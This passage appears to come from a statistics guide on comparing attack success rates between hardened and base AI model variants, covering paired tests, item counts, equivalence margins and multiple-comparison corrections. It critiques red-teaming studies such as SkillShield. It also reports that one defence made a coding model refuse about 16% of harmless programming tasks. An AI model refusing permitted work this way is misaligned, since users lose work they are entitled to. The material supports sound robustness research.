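A paired analysis also needs an interval that accounts for the pairing. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can provide one if each draw keeps both variants' results for an item together. For the running example, a program would draw eight items at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It would then recalculate the chosen measure and repeat the process perhaps 2,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of the recalculated values is a simple 95% interval.

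The resampling must keep the rows of the table intact even when the measure is the pooled A, because the pairing affects the precision of A, though not its value. In the running example, resampling whole items gives A a standard error of about 0.09. Resampling the two columns separately would raise it to about 0.14, because some resamples would then contain mostly easy items for one variant and mostly hard ones for the other.

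When the program draws an item, it should also include all of that item's trials. The item's observed ASR already contains the chance variation from those trials, so resampling individual trials as well would count that variation twice. If several items are close paraphrases, the program should draw them as a group.

Ruscio and Gera recommend the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles used as limits to allow for bias and for a standard error that changes with the true value. With 1,999 resamples, their interval for the 0.66 in the promises example runs from 0.596 to 0.711, extending further below the estimate than above it. rcompanion's function uses 1,000 resamples and the simpler percentile method by default, so users have to request BCa.

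Neither method can compensate for having very few items. In the running example, only item 3 favours the base variant, and it is missing from about 34% of resamples. In those resamples, paired superiority and the rank-biserial correlation are both exactly 1. The percentile interval for paired superiority runs from 0.625 to 1, which appears to rule out 0.5. But an exact binomial interval for seven items out of eight runs from 0.47 to 0.997, which includes 0.5 and is consistent with the sign test's p-value of 0.070.

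If all eight items had favoured the hardened variant, every resample would have given a paired superiority of 1, and the bootstrap interval would have had zero width. The exact binomial interval would have run from 0.63 to 1. The exact interval is therefore the safer choice for paired superiority when there are few items and no ties.

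## How many items and how many trials are enough?

The number of items limits what a paired comparison can show, and extra trials only partly make up for having too few items. The exact signed-rank test needs at least six items on which the variants differ to give a p-value below 0.05, and about 25 to have a good chance of detecting a variant that is better on 80% of items. With one pass-or-fail result per item, detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points often takes several hundred items.

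### The smallest p-value a test can return

With n non-zero differences, the signed-rank test has 2ⁿ equally likely sign assignments. In the two most extreme ones, all the differences have the same sign, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Non-zero differences | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00098 |

With five items, the result cannot be significant at 0.05 even if every attack succeeds against the base variant and none succeeds against the hardened one. Running a thousand trials per item would not help, because it would make each difference more precise without adding sign assignments. Items on which the variants tie do not help either, so a test set of 200 items with 195 ties has the same minimum p-value as one with five items.

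The smallest possible p-value matters more when the threshold is stricter. A study that compares ten pairs of variants might divide the threshold by ten (the Bonferroni correction), which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. It then needs at least nine non-zero differences, because the smallest possible p-value with eight is 0.0078.

A p-value below the floor must come from an approximation. In one of Arcuri and Briand's examples, six differences of identical size all favour the same algorithm, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.019, although the floor for six differences is 0.031. The normal approximation explains this value. All six differences share the rank 3.5, so the positive rank sum is 21, compared with an expected 10.5. The standard deviation for these tied ranks is 4.29. After the usual half-point correction, the sum is 10/4.29 = 2.33 standard deviations above its expected value, which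 gives p = 0.0197, apparently truncated to 0.019 in the paper. The exact and approximate p-values are both below 0.05, but in a study with two comparisons and a corrected threshold of 0.025, only the approximate one would be significant.

Even with enough items to get under the threshold, a significant result may be unlikely. Suppose hardening lowers the ASR on 80% of all possible items and raises it by equally large amounts on the other 20%. With eight items, significance at 0.05 requires the negative ranks to sum to 3 or less, which happens only 30% of the time. The probability rises to about 69% with 20 items and reaches the conventional 80% with about 25.

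### How far A can stray by chance

Small samples also make A unreliable. Suppose researchers run each of two equally robust variants five times, and no two scores tie. The first variant's runs can occupy 252 different sets of places in the combined ranking, all equally likely. A is at least 0.71, the usual threshold for a "large" effect, when the first variant scores higher in 18 or more of the 25 pairwise comparisons. That happens in 39 of the orderings, and another 39 give an equally large effect in the other direction. Researchers would therefore find a large effect 31% of the time when there is no difference. A would fall short of even a "small" effect in only 40 orderings, or 16%.

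| Results per variant | A at least "small" by chance | A at least "large" by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 31% |
| 10 | 68% | 12% |
| 30 | 43% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 14% | almost never |

The table counts effects in both directions. With m and n results in the two groups and no true difference, the standard deviation of A is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)],

which is 0.19 for two groups of five and 0.04 for two groups of 100.

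These figures assume independent results, such as whole runs. If the results are ASRs on shared items, A usually stays closer to 0.5, because both sets of results include the same hard and easy items. Sharing items does not keep paired superiority close to 0.5 in this way. With five items and no ties, it is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 in 12 of the 32 possible sign assignments (37.5%).

Arcuri and Briand illustrate the effect of sample size with two pairs of success counts. If one algorithm succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10, p is 0.649. If they succeed in 70 of 100 and 50 of 100, p is 0.005. Each algorithm's success rate is the same in both experiments, so A is 0.6 in both, but only the second experiment gives much reason to believe that the algorithms differ.

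They advise running each algorithm at least 1,000 times on each problem. Researchers who cannot should explain why and report how long the whole experiment took, because stopping at 30 runs is hard to justify if those runs took only an hour. This is good advice for a claim about particular problems, but in a robustness comparison, more runs repeat the same items, so they reduce only part of the uncertainty about items in general.

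### The trade-off between items and trials

The observed differences between variants vary from item to item for two reasons. Hardening may really help more on some items than on others, and the trials add luck. For n items with K trials per variant on each, the variance of the mean difference is

(V + T/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the true item differences and T is the trial noise, meaning the variance of the difference between one trial of each variant on the same item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the technical article behind Anthropic's recommendations, derives the same kind of formula for the score of a single model.

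Suppose V is 0.04, so that the true differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and T is 0.32. (An ASR of 20% contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the trial noise, so two such ASRs give 0.32.) The standard errors of the mean difference, in percentage points, are then:

| Trials per variant and item | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
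| Unlimited | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Running ten trials on each of 50 items takes 500 trials per variant, as does running one trial on each of 500 items, but the standard error is 3.8 points in the first case and 2.7 in the second. They differ because the formula's term for trial noise, T/(nK), depends only on the total number of trials, while its term for differences between items, V/n, shrinks only with more items. Even unlimited trials on 50 items would leave a slightly larger standard error than a single trial on each of 500.

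More trials are still worthwhile when trial noise is the larger part. Miller recommends adding trials until T/K is much smaller than V. In his example, a model answers questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the model's score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are added.

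*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models on ability benchmarks. It found that in paired comparisons, the noise between trials, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, two typical models with a success rate of about 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this difference to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

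Averaging can help even more when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. Two variants of one model may also behave similarly in a robustness test, but a defence that works on some kinds of item and fails on others would make V much larger.

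Researchers can estimate both parts from their own data. In the running example, the eight item-level differences have a variance of 0.0213. The trial noise estimated from the ASRs is about 0.34, which gives 0.017 when divided by 20 trials. Subtracting this from the variance gives an estimate for V of about 0.004, or a standard deviation of 6.5 points. About four fifths of the variance in the observed differences could therefore come from trial noise.

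With 100 trials per item instead of 20, the standard error of the 21.25-point gap would fall from 5.2 points to about 3.1. With 40 items of the same kind and 20 trials on each, which takes the same total number of trials, it would fall to about 2.3. (Eight items give only a very rough estimate of V. The subtraction can even produce a negative number, in which case the natural estimate is zero.)

New items usually cost more than new trials, because someone must write and check them. If each item has a fixed cost and each additional trial of both variants has another, the most economical number of trials per item is

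K = √[(T/V) × (cost of an item / cost of a trial)].

With T/V = 8, as in the table, a study should use four trials per item if an item costs twice as much as a trial, and 20 if it costs 50 times as much.

### Why trials do not count as extra pairs

A results file often has one row for each trial of each item, so an analyst could easily run a paired test on all 160 rows of the running example instead of on the eight items. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

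Matching trial 3 of one variant with trial 3 of the other is also arbitrary, because nothing links them. Depending on the order of successes in the log, between 36 and 86 of the 160 rows would be discordant. The chi-squared form of McNemar's test would then give a p-value between about 0.00000001 and 0.0002, while the signed-rank test on the eight items gives 0.016.

Matching makes sense if trial 3 uses the same attack text or the same random seed for both variants. But the rows for one item are still not independent, because they share whatever makes hardening work well or badly on that item.

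Treating trials as independent can produce many false positives. Suppose V = 0.04 and T = 0.32, as before, and hardening makes no difference on average across all possible items, though it helps on some and hurts on others. With 50 items and ten trials each, a test that treats all 500 rows as independent would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level about 17% of the time. With 100 trials per item, it would do so about 57% of the time. The extra trials raise the false-positive rate because they increase the apparent sample size while the number of items stays the same.

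A trial-level analysis can be valid for a narrower claim. The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the two variants' successes within each item and needs no matching between trials. In the running example it gives p = 0.00001, which is strong evidence that the variants differ on at least some of these eight items, but not that hardening would help on other items.

### How much ASR varies from run to run

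Repeated trials capture only the randomness in the steps that researchers repeat. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a specification for safety tests, lists three sources of randomness in an ASR: generating the attack, running the model and judging the response automatically. Sending one saved prompt to the model 20 times leaves out the first. If that prompt happened to be unusually effective, the attack would be more likely to succeed in all 20 trials.

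Repeating only the later steps may change the ASR very little. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports differences of at most 1 to 3 percentage points from randomness in some remotely queried models. It describes hardware randomness in locally run models as usually negligible.

Repeating the attack can have a larger effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same attack on 100 items three times with different seeds against the same undefended model. The average correlation between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62. With an ASR of about 74%, this implies that roughly 15 of the 100 items would have different outcomes in two runs (2 × 0.74 × 0.26 × 0.38 = 0.146).

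Many of these changes cancel out in the overall ASR. If each of the 15 items is equally likely to change in either direction, the ASRs of two runs typically differ by about 4 points, and by more than 7.5 points about one time in 20. A researcher who attacked two identical copies of this model once each could therefore easily see a gap that looked like a modest effect of hardening.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also repeated attacks with five different seeds. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the highest and lowest ASRs differed by at most 20 points, but for one they differed by 50. Their test set had only ten prompts, so a single changed outcome moved the ASR by 10 points. For comparison, in five sets of ten coin tosses, the highest and lowest shares of heads differ by more than 30 points on average. The spread across the five seeds is therefore a poor guide to how much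 the ASR would vary on a larger test set.

Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the ASR itself matters, not just the ranking of attacks. Averaging three independent runs reduces the standard error from seed variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from using only ten prompts.

If an attack run produces one text that researchers add to every item, a lucky text raises the ASR throughout the test set. Adding more items does not average this out, and only further runs of the attack show how much the ASR varies between runs. If the attack prepares a separate text for each item, the luck is mostly independent across items, so adding more items reduces its effect, as it does with other trial noise.

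### The minimum detectable difference

Before an experiment, researchers can calculate the smallest true difference it would be likely to detect. With a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, this minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the estimate to reach significance 80% of the time.

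When each item has one pass-or-fail result, the formula becomes

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(discordant share / items).

With 100 items and 20% of them discordant, it gives 2.8 × √(0.20/100) = 0.125, or 12.5 points. A defence that truly lowers the ASR by 5 points would usually go undetected in such an experiment. Solving the formula for the number of items gives the following approximate requirements:

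| True difference in ASR | Items needed, 10% discordant | Items needed, 20% discordant | Items needed, 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of items. (The formula slightly overstates the requirement when the difference is large compared with the discordant share.)

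The discordant share is unknown before the experiment, so researchers need a pilot study or a guess. Wang found that on many ability benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference with one answer per question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For an ASR of 30%, this suggests a discordant share of about 21%, which is reasonably close to the 17.5% in the 200-item example used for McNemar's test. A more cautious value is 2p(1 − p), or 42%, which assumes that success against one variant is independent of success against the other.

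The repeated attacks by Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that about 15% of the items would be discordant even with two identical models, so the minimum detectable difference for one run on 100 items would be nearly 11 points. Averaging several runs per variant would lower this minimum by reducing the random variation in each item's result.

For graded results, analysts can estimate the smallest reliably detectable difference by multiplying the standard error of the mean difference by 2.8. In the running example, this is 2.8 × 5.2, or about 14 points. The true figure is somewhat larger because the normal approximation is too optimistic with so few items. For the designs compared earlier, the same calculation gives about 10.6 points for 50 items with ten trials each and 7.5 points for 500 items with one trial each.

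Users who try to account for pairing can get the wrong number of items from common sample-size calculators. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their item-level results, a comparison that requires 1,028 items. A user might instead take the number per group from an unpaired calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation. With G*Power, the R package pwr or the formula in Cohen's textbook, this shortcut gives 515, about half the correct number. The calculators are correct, but their output refers to the variance of one group, while a difference includes the variance of both.

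### Published rankings that miss the standard

Kotawala applied the 80% standard to two public leaderboards for language models. A comparison counts as "resolved" if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons among five models were unresolved. Their distribution by size of gap was:

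| Gap between two models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

These benchmarks have roughly 1,000 to 10,000 questions, while many robustness tests have only 100 to 500 items. Correcting for all 40 comparisons would multiply the required number of questions by about 2.1 and raise the number of unresolved comparisons to 14.

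Even a very large test set may be too small to separate models with neighbouring ranks. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved, and more were unresolved when the analysis allowed for related questions. One of the four gaps was only 0.08 points.

An unresolved comparison does not show that the models are equally good, nor does it invalidate a significant p-value. For example, the 0.46-point gap on 10,042 questions gave p = 0.049 by chi-squared. That gap is just under 2 standard errors from zero, but the 80% power standard requires 2.8. The required number of items depends on the square of the ratio between these two numbers, so the benchmark has about half the questions it needs. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new set of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time.

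Similarly, the observed gap of 7.5 points in the 200-item example is significant but smaller than the minimum detectable difference, which is 8.3 points when 17.5% of the items are discordant.

Researchers planning a study should choose the difference they care about in advance. If they use the observed gap afterwards, the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend on the same ratio of gap to standard error. Kotawala uses observed gaps only to describe how large a benchmark would have to be. To check the formula, Kotawala repeatedly drew samples of the prescribed size from three real comparisons. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

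When a test set is too small for the effect, it can show the effect in the wrong direction. Lin (2026, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*) tested ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model should see. On all 900 questions, the effects were small, and no selection method was significantly better than evenly spaced frames. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the results, 35.8% reversed the direction of the effect. The minimum detectable difference for 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, but studies in this field often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

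Lin's own early results had the same weakness. One method appeared to gain 6.5 points on the first 200 questions but only 1.7 on all 900. Those 200 questions were also used for development, which may have further inflated the early estimate. The audit covers accuracy on video questions, not robustness, but the arithmetic for 200 paired pass-or-fail results is the same.

### Error bars on small test sets

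The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this works for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. The paper finds that the error bars on small benchmarks are usually far too short. It recommends other methods that are also easy to use, including Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a prior assumption about plausible values.

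The usual 95% interval can fail badly on a small test. Suppose the true ASR is 5% and the test has 20 independent items with one trial each. There is a 36% chance that no attack succeeds, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Over all possible outcomes, the interval contains the true 5% only about 64% of the time. For zero successes out of 20, the Wilson interval, a common alternative for proportions, runs from 0% to 16%.

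The same problem affects paired differences. Suppose four of 30 items are discordant, all in favour of the hardened variant. The gap is 13.3 points, and the usual interval of about 1 to 25 points suggests a significant improvement, but the exact form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.125.

Miller is more favourable to the CLT and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages when there are many questions. Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about benchmarks with thousands of questions, but their positions are harder to reconcile for a set like HumanEval, which has only 164 problems but still gets CLT error bars in Miller's paper. Many robustness tests are about that size, and if the ASR is near 0% or 100%, or only a few items are discordant, it is safer to follow the warning from Bowyer and colleagues.

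With eight items, the choice of method noticeably changes the interval. In the running example, the CLT interval for the mean difference is 11 to 31 points. The t-distribution interval, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation, is 9 to 33 points. The exact signed-rank interval calculated earlier is 7.5 to 35 points. All three exclude zero, but the CLT interval is about a quarter shorter than the exact one.

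## How should the effect size and the p-value be read together?

The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the difference, so a small effect can have a low p-value and a large effect a high one. The two numbers can combine in four ways:

| Effect | p-value | Correct reading | Common wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | Chance alone is a poor explanation, and the interval shows how large the difference could be | The true difference is as large as the estimate |
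| Small | Low | There is good evidence of a difference, but it may be too small to matter | The defence is important because the result is significant |
| Large | High | The true difference could be large, but chance could also explain the result | The defence does nothing, or its effect is certainly large |
| Small | High | The data show no clear difference, and only a narrow interval can rule out an important one | The variants are equally robust |

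"Large" and "small" refer here to what would matter in use, which the usual thresholds for A cannot settle.

All four wrong readings are common. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations, including the beliefs that a significant result is an important one and that a non-significant result means a small effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and reports widespread errors, even among statisticians and methodology instructors. Showing estimates with confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some of the errors, but many remained.

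A small effect with a low p-value usually comes from a large test set. Suppose researchers attack two variants once on each of 20,000 items, and the discordant items split 1,100 to 900 in favour of the hardened one. McNemar's test gives p = 0.000008, but the gap is only 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The data are strong evidence that the variants differ, but only by a small amount.

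The running example has a large effect (a gap of 21.25 points) and a low p-value (0.016), but the exact interval runs from 7.5 to 35 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the estimate. Significant results from small tests need extra caution. With 100 items, 20% of them discordant, a gap must reach about 9 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least three quarters.

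### A large effect that lacks support

*SkillShield* tests a defence that adds security instructions to the system prompt of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands. One experiment compares two ways of fitting instructions for several kinds of threat into a limited space. Either a language model rewrites them into one text, or the researchers join the separate texts and cut the result to length. Across six models, the paper reports W = 2 (the smaller rank sum), p = 0.094 and a rank-biserial correlation of 0.81. Readers can check all three figures from the published attack success rates (ASRs).

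| Model | ASR, rewritten | ASR, joined | Reduction in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 42.2% | 40.9% | 1.3 | 1 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 33.7% | 38.5% | −4.8 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 33.1% | 28.1% | 5.0 | 3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 31.6% | 15.2% | 16.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0% | 17.4% | 19.6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 39.7% | 19.1% | 20.6 | 6 |

Only Seed has a higher ASR with the joined text, so the negative rank sum is 2 and the positive rank sum is 19. The correlation is (19 − 2)/21 = 0.81. Of the 64 possible sign assignments, three have a negative rank sum of 2 or less: no negative signs, only rank 1 negative, or only rank 2 negative. Doubling that count to include the other direction gives a p-value of 6/64 = 0.094, so all three figures are correct.

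The correlation doesn't measure how easily six differences could be this one-sided by chance. *SkillShield* calls a correlation of 0.5 or more, in either direction, large. If the two texts were equally good, six pairs would produce a "large" effect in 20 of the 64 possible sign assignments, or 31% of the time. That falls to 25% with eight pairs and about 2% with 27.

One exception among six models is enough to prevent significance, since p would have been 0.0625 even if Seed's difference had been the smallest. The average reduction is 9.7 points, with a 95% t-interval from about −1.5 to 21 points, so joining the texts could be much better or make almost no difference. The paper's appendix reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but its main text concludes that the rewriting accounts for much of the lost protection. That conclusion may hold for DeepSeek and Qwen3, where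 the reductions are near 20 points, but the test across models gives it only weak support as a general rule.

### Ties, low baselines and eight families

*SkillShield*'s main tests compare two versions of the defence with five existing defences on six models, which makes 60 comparisons for each of two outcomes. The first outcome is the ASR for harmful commands, paired across 27 categories. The second is a severity score from 0 to 10 for malicious code, paired across eight malware families. The paper divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the five comparisons for each version and model, giving 0.01. Of the 60 comparisons, 54 met this threshold on the first outcome and 31 on the second.

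The paper reports that all 85 significant results have large effects, but this follows from the significance threshold of 0.01. With 27 non-zero differences, p can fall below 0.01 only if the rank-biserial correlation is at least about 0.56. With eight non-zero differences, the correlation must be exactly 1, because if even the smallest difference goes the other way, p rises to 0.016. The effect size would have been more informative for the comparisons that did not reach significance.

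Many of these failures came from ties. When both defences reduced severity to zero for a family, the signed-rank test discarded the pair. Of the 29 non-significant comparisons on malicious code, 13 had fewer than eight untied families, and in 11 of those the new defence had the lower score on every untied family. With seven or fewer untied families, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0156, so these comparisons could not pass. It would be wrong to describe those 11 as "no difference", and misleading to quote only their correlation of 1, which ignores the ties.

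Low baselines cause a related problem, because a score near zero leaves a new defence little room to improve. When the researchers reworded the malicious requests, the number of significant comparisons on malicious code fell from 31 to 19 with one rewording and 12 with the other. *SkillShield* attributes this partly to lower severity under the existing defences, which fell from 2.01 to 1.38 and 1.19, and partly to extra ties. But severity under the new defence rose from 0.42 to 0.56 and 0.68. Its average advantage therefore shrank from 1.59 to 0.82 and 0.51, so the drop in significant comparisons reflects a smaller benefit as well as weaker tests.

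A paired test can be informative even when the baseline is zero. None of the existing defences caused a model to refuse any of 731 harmless programming tasks on safety grounds, and *SkillShield* reports no p-values for refusals on the grounds that a paired test would be uninformative. This is reasonable for most versions of the new defence, which caused at most five refusals, because a split of 5 to 0 gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0625. But one version made Qwen3 refuse 16.3% of the tasks, or about 119, and a split of 119 to 0 is very strong evidence that refusals increased.

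### Why a high p-value does not show equal robustness

Developers who compress or fine-tune a model often want to show that the new variant is as robust as the original. A non-significant result cannot show this, because the test may have had too few items to detect a difference. With five items, the two-sided signed-rank test can never reach p < 0.05, so it would find no significant difference even if the compressed variant were much less robust.

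Suppose researchers attack an original and a compressed variant on 150 items. The attack succeeds only against the compressed variant on 17 items and only against the original on 14. The compressed variant's ASR is 2 points higher, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.72. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −4 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with equal robustness, but also with the compressed variant's ASR being several points higher.

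Compression can change many individual outcomes, which makes small gaps hard to measure. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) compared compressed models with their 16-bit originals, using a keyword rule to detect refusals. For 22% of prompts, storing the weights of Phi-3.5-mini in 4 bits changed whether the model refused.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals on ability benchmarks. In 145 of them both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different items correctly. Two models with the same ASR can therefore still behave differently on individual prompts.

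### Testing for equivalence or non-inferiority

To support a claim of equal robustness, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would accept. An equivalence test checks whether the true difference lies within the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test checks only whether any loss of robustness in the new variant is smaller than the margin, which is usually what matters for a compressed model.

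The standard equivalence method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test is of the hypothesis that the new variant is worse by at least the margin, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. Showing equivalence requires rejecting both. With a threshold of 0.05 for each test, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within the margin, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Non-inferiority requires only the limit on the worse side to lie within the margin.

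In the 150-item example, the interval's lower limit of −4 is within the 5-point margin, but its upper limit of +8 is not, so the data show neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. The two one-sided tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.21, and the larger is the p-value for equivalence. With 750 items and the same proportions, the gap would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from about −0.7 to +4.7, which is within the margin.

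For graded results, an analyst can subtract the margin from every item-level difference and apply one-sided signed-rank tests, which assume that the differences are symmetric around their centre. A bootstrap interval for the mean gap avoids that assumption but needs a reasonable number of items.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin set for equivalence. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations to see whether safety scores change when models work inside larger programs. One such program, ReAct, which has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The reduction was significant but within the preregistered margin of 2 points. Gringras also warns that pooled results hide large differences between models, so equivalence on average does not establish equivalence for each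 model.

*NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, found the same combination using a much wider margin of 10 points. McNemar's test detected differences for four of 12 models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the paper describes them as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 2-point margin could have led to a very different conclusion.

The choice of margin therefore needs a reason. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving to a larger model. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), on removing learned classes from image models, sets 5 points in advance because random seeds alone cause variation of 3 to 4 points. It also argues that a difference of this size would not matter to an attacker.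 The second reason is more relevant, because a difference within the noise can still be harmful. The original ASR matters too, since a 5-point margin might be acceptable at an ASR of 50% but would allow an ASR of 2% to more than triple.

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough for the result to pass. In *PRISM* (2026), a paper on changing how language models use tools, all five comparisons met a 7-point margin. A reviewer suggested that margin after the researchers had seen the main results, so the paper calls the finding exploratory.

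Equivalence can require many items. Singh calculates the number as

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √(discordant share) / margin]²,

assuming that the true gap is zero. In one example, two 4-bit versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.66% of them. The formula gives 2,730 problems for a 2-point margin. Singh describes this as giving an equivalence test 80% power, but that is correct only for non-inferiority. An equivalence test must succeed on both sides, which with 2,730 problems happens only 60% of the time. For 80% power, 1.282 should replace 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 3,800. If the true gap is not zero, the test needs still more.

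The number of discordant items also helps to show whether a high p-value comes with good evidence that two models are similar. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined whether a method of speeding up text generation made models less safe. Three McNemar tests gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. Splits of 2 to 0 and 3 to 1 would give the last two values, and so few disagreements in a large test set would be good evidence of similarity. The researchers did not rely on the high p-values, but also ran 27 equivalence tests with a 3-point margin, and 25 passed. The two failures were on ability benchmarks where the observed difference was zero, and the paper attributes them to a flaw in the interval formula when scores are at their maximum.

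### Many variants or attacks

Each additional test makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. If ten defences do nothing and researchers test each independently at 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict after the first step. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

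For example, suppose a defence beats five others on every untied malware family, with eight, eight, seven, seven and six untied families:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0078 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.0156 | 0.01 | 0.0167 |
| 0.0156 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0.031 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only two of the five results are significant with Bonferroni, but all five are with Holm. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity. Some of the 11 one-sided comparisons in *SkillShield* might have been significant with Holm.

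Arcuri and Briand advise against Bonferroni correction because it makes real differences harder to detect, and because a practitioner who must use one of several algorithms will choose the best performer whether or not its advantage is significant. They would rather see the uncorrected p-values. The loss of power is a serious problem in robustness studies, where researchers often cannot easily obtain more items. A developer can reasonably pick the variant with the lowest ASR without any test, because picking it does not require claiming that it is better. But researchers who try ten defences and claim that the best one works need to allow for the other nine. Holm's correction loses less power than Bonferroni's, and publishing every uncorrected p-value lets readers apply their own correction.

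Researchers must also decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. *SkillShield* corrects for five comparisons at a time. Correcting for all 60 would lower the threshold to 0.0008, which no comparison across eight families could reach. At a threshold of 0.01, chance would produce at most 0.6 significant results in 60 tests on average, so it cannot explain totals of 54 and 31. Chance is harder to rule out for a single result. One comparison favoured an existing defence with p = 0.047, but 120 tests would give up to six p-values that low if no defence differed from any other.

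A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. If developers claim that a compressed variant is non-inferior against all five attacks, they can test each at 0.05, because one failed test makes the whole claim fail. If they want to name the attacks for which non-inferiority holds, they should correct for the number of tests. *PRISM* made this correction for its five equivalence claims by using 98% intervals instead of 90% ones.

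Corrected p-values can also be borderline. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* reports Holm-adjusted p-values of 0.051 for non-inferiority at two model sizes. A value of 0.049 would be almost the same evidence, but readers can see this only if the paper gives the exact p-value.

### What to report

A complete report of the running example would contain the following:

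| Information | Running example |
|---|---|
| ASRs and gap | 53.75% (base) and 32.5% (hardened), a gap of 21.25 points |
| Interval for the gap, with its method | 9 to 33 points (95%, t-distribution over items) |
| Effect size and its type | paired rank-biserial correlation 0.94, paired superiority 0.875 |
| Exact p-value and test | 0.016, exact two-sided signed-rank test |
| Items and trials | 8 items, 20 trials per variant on each |
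| Direction and ties | 7 items favour the hardened variant, 1 the base variant, no ties |
| Number of comparisons | 1, so no correction |

A report that claims equivalence or non-inferiority should also give the margin, the reason for it and the date the researchers set it.

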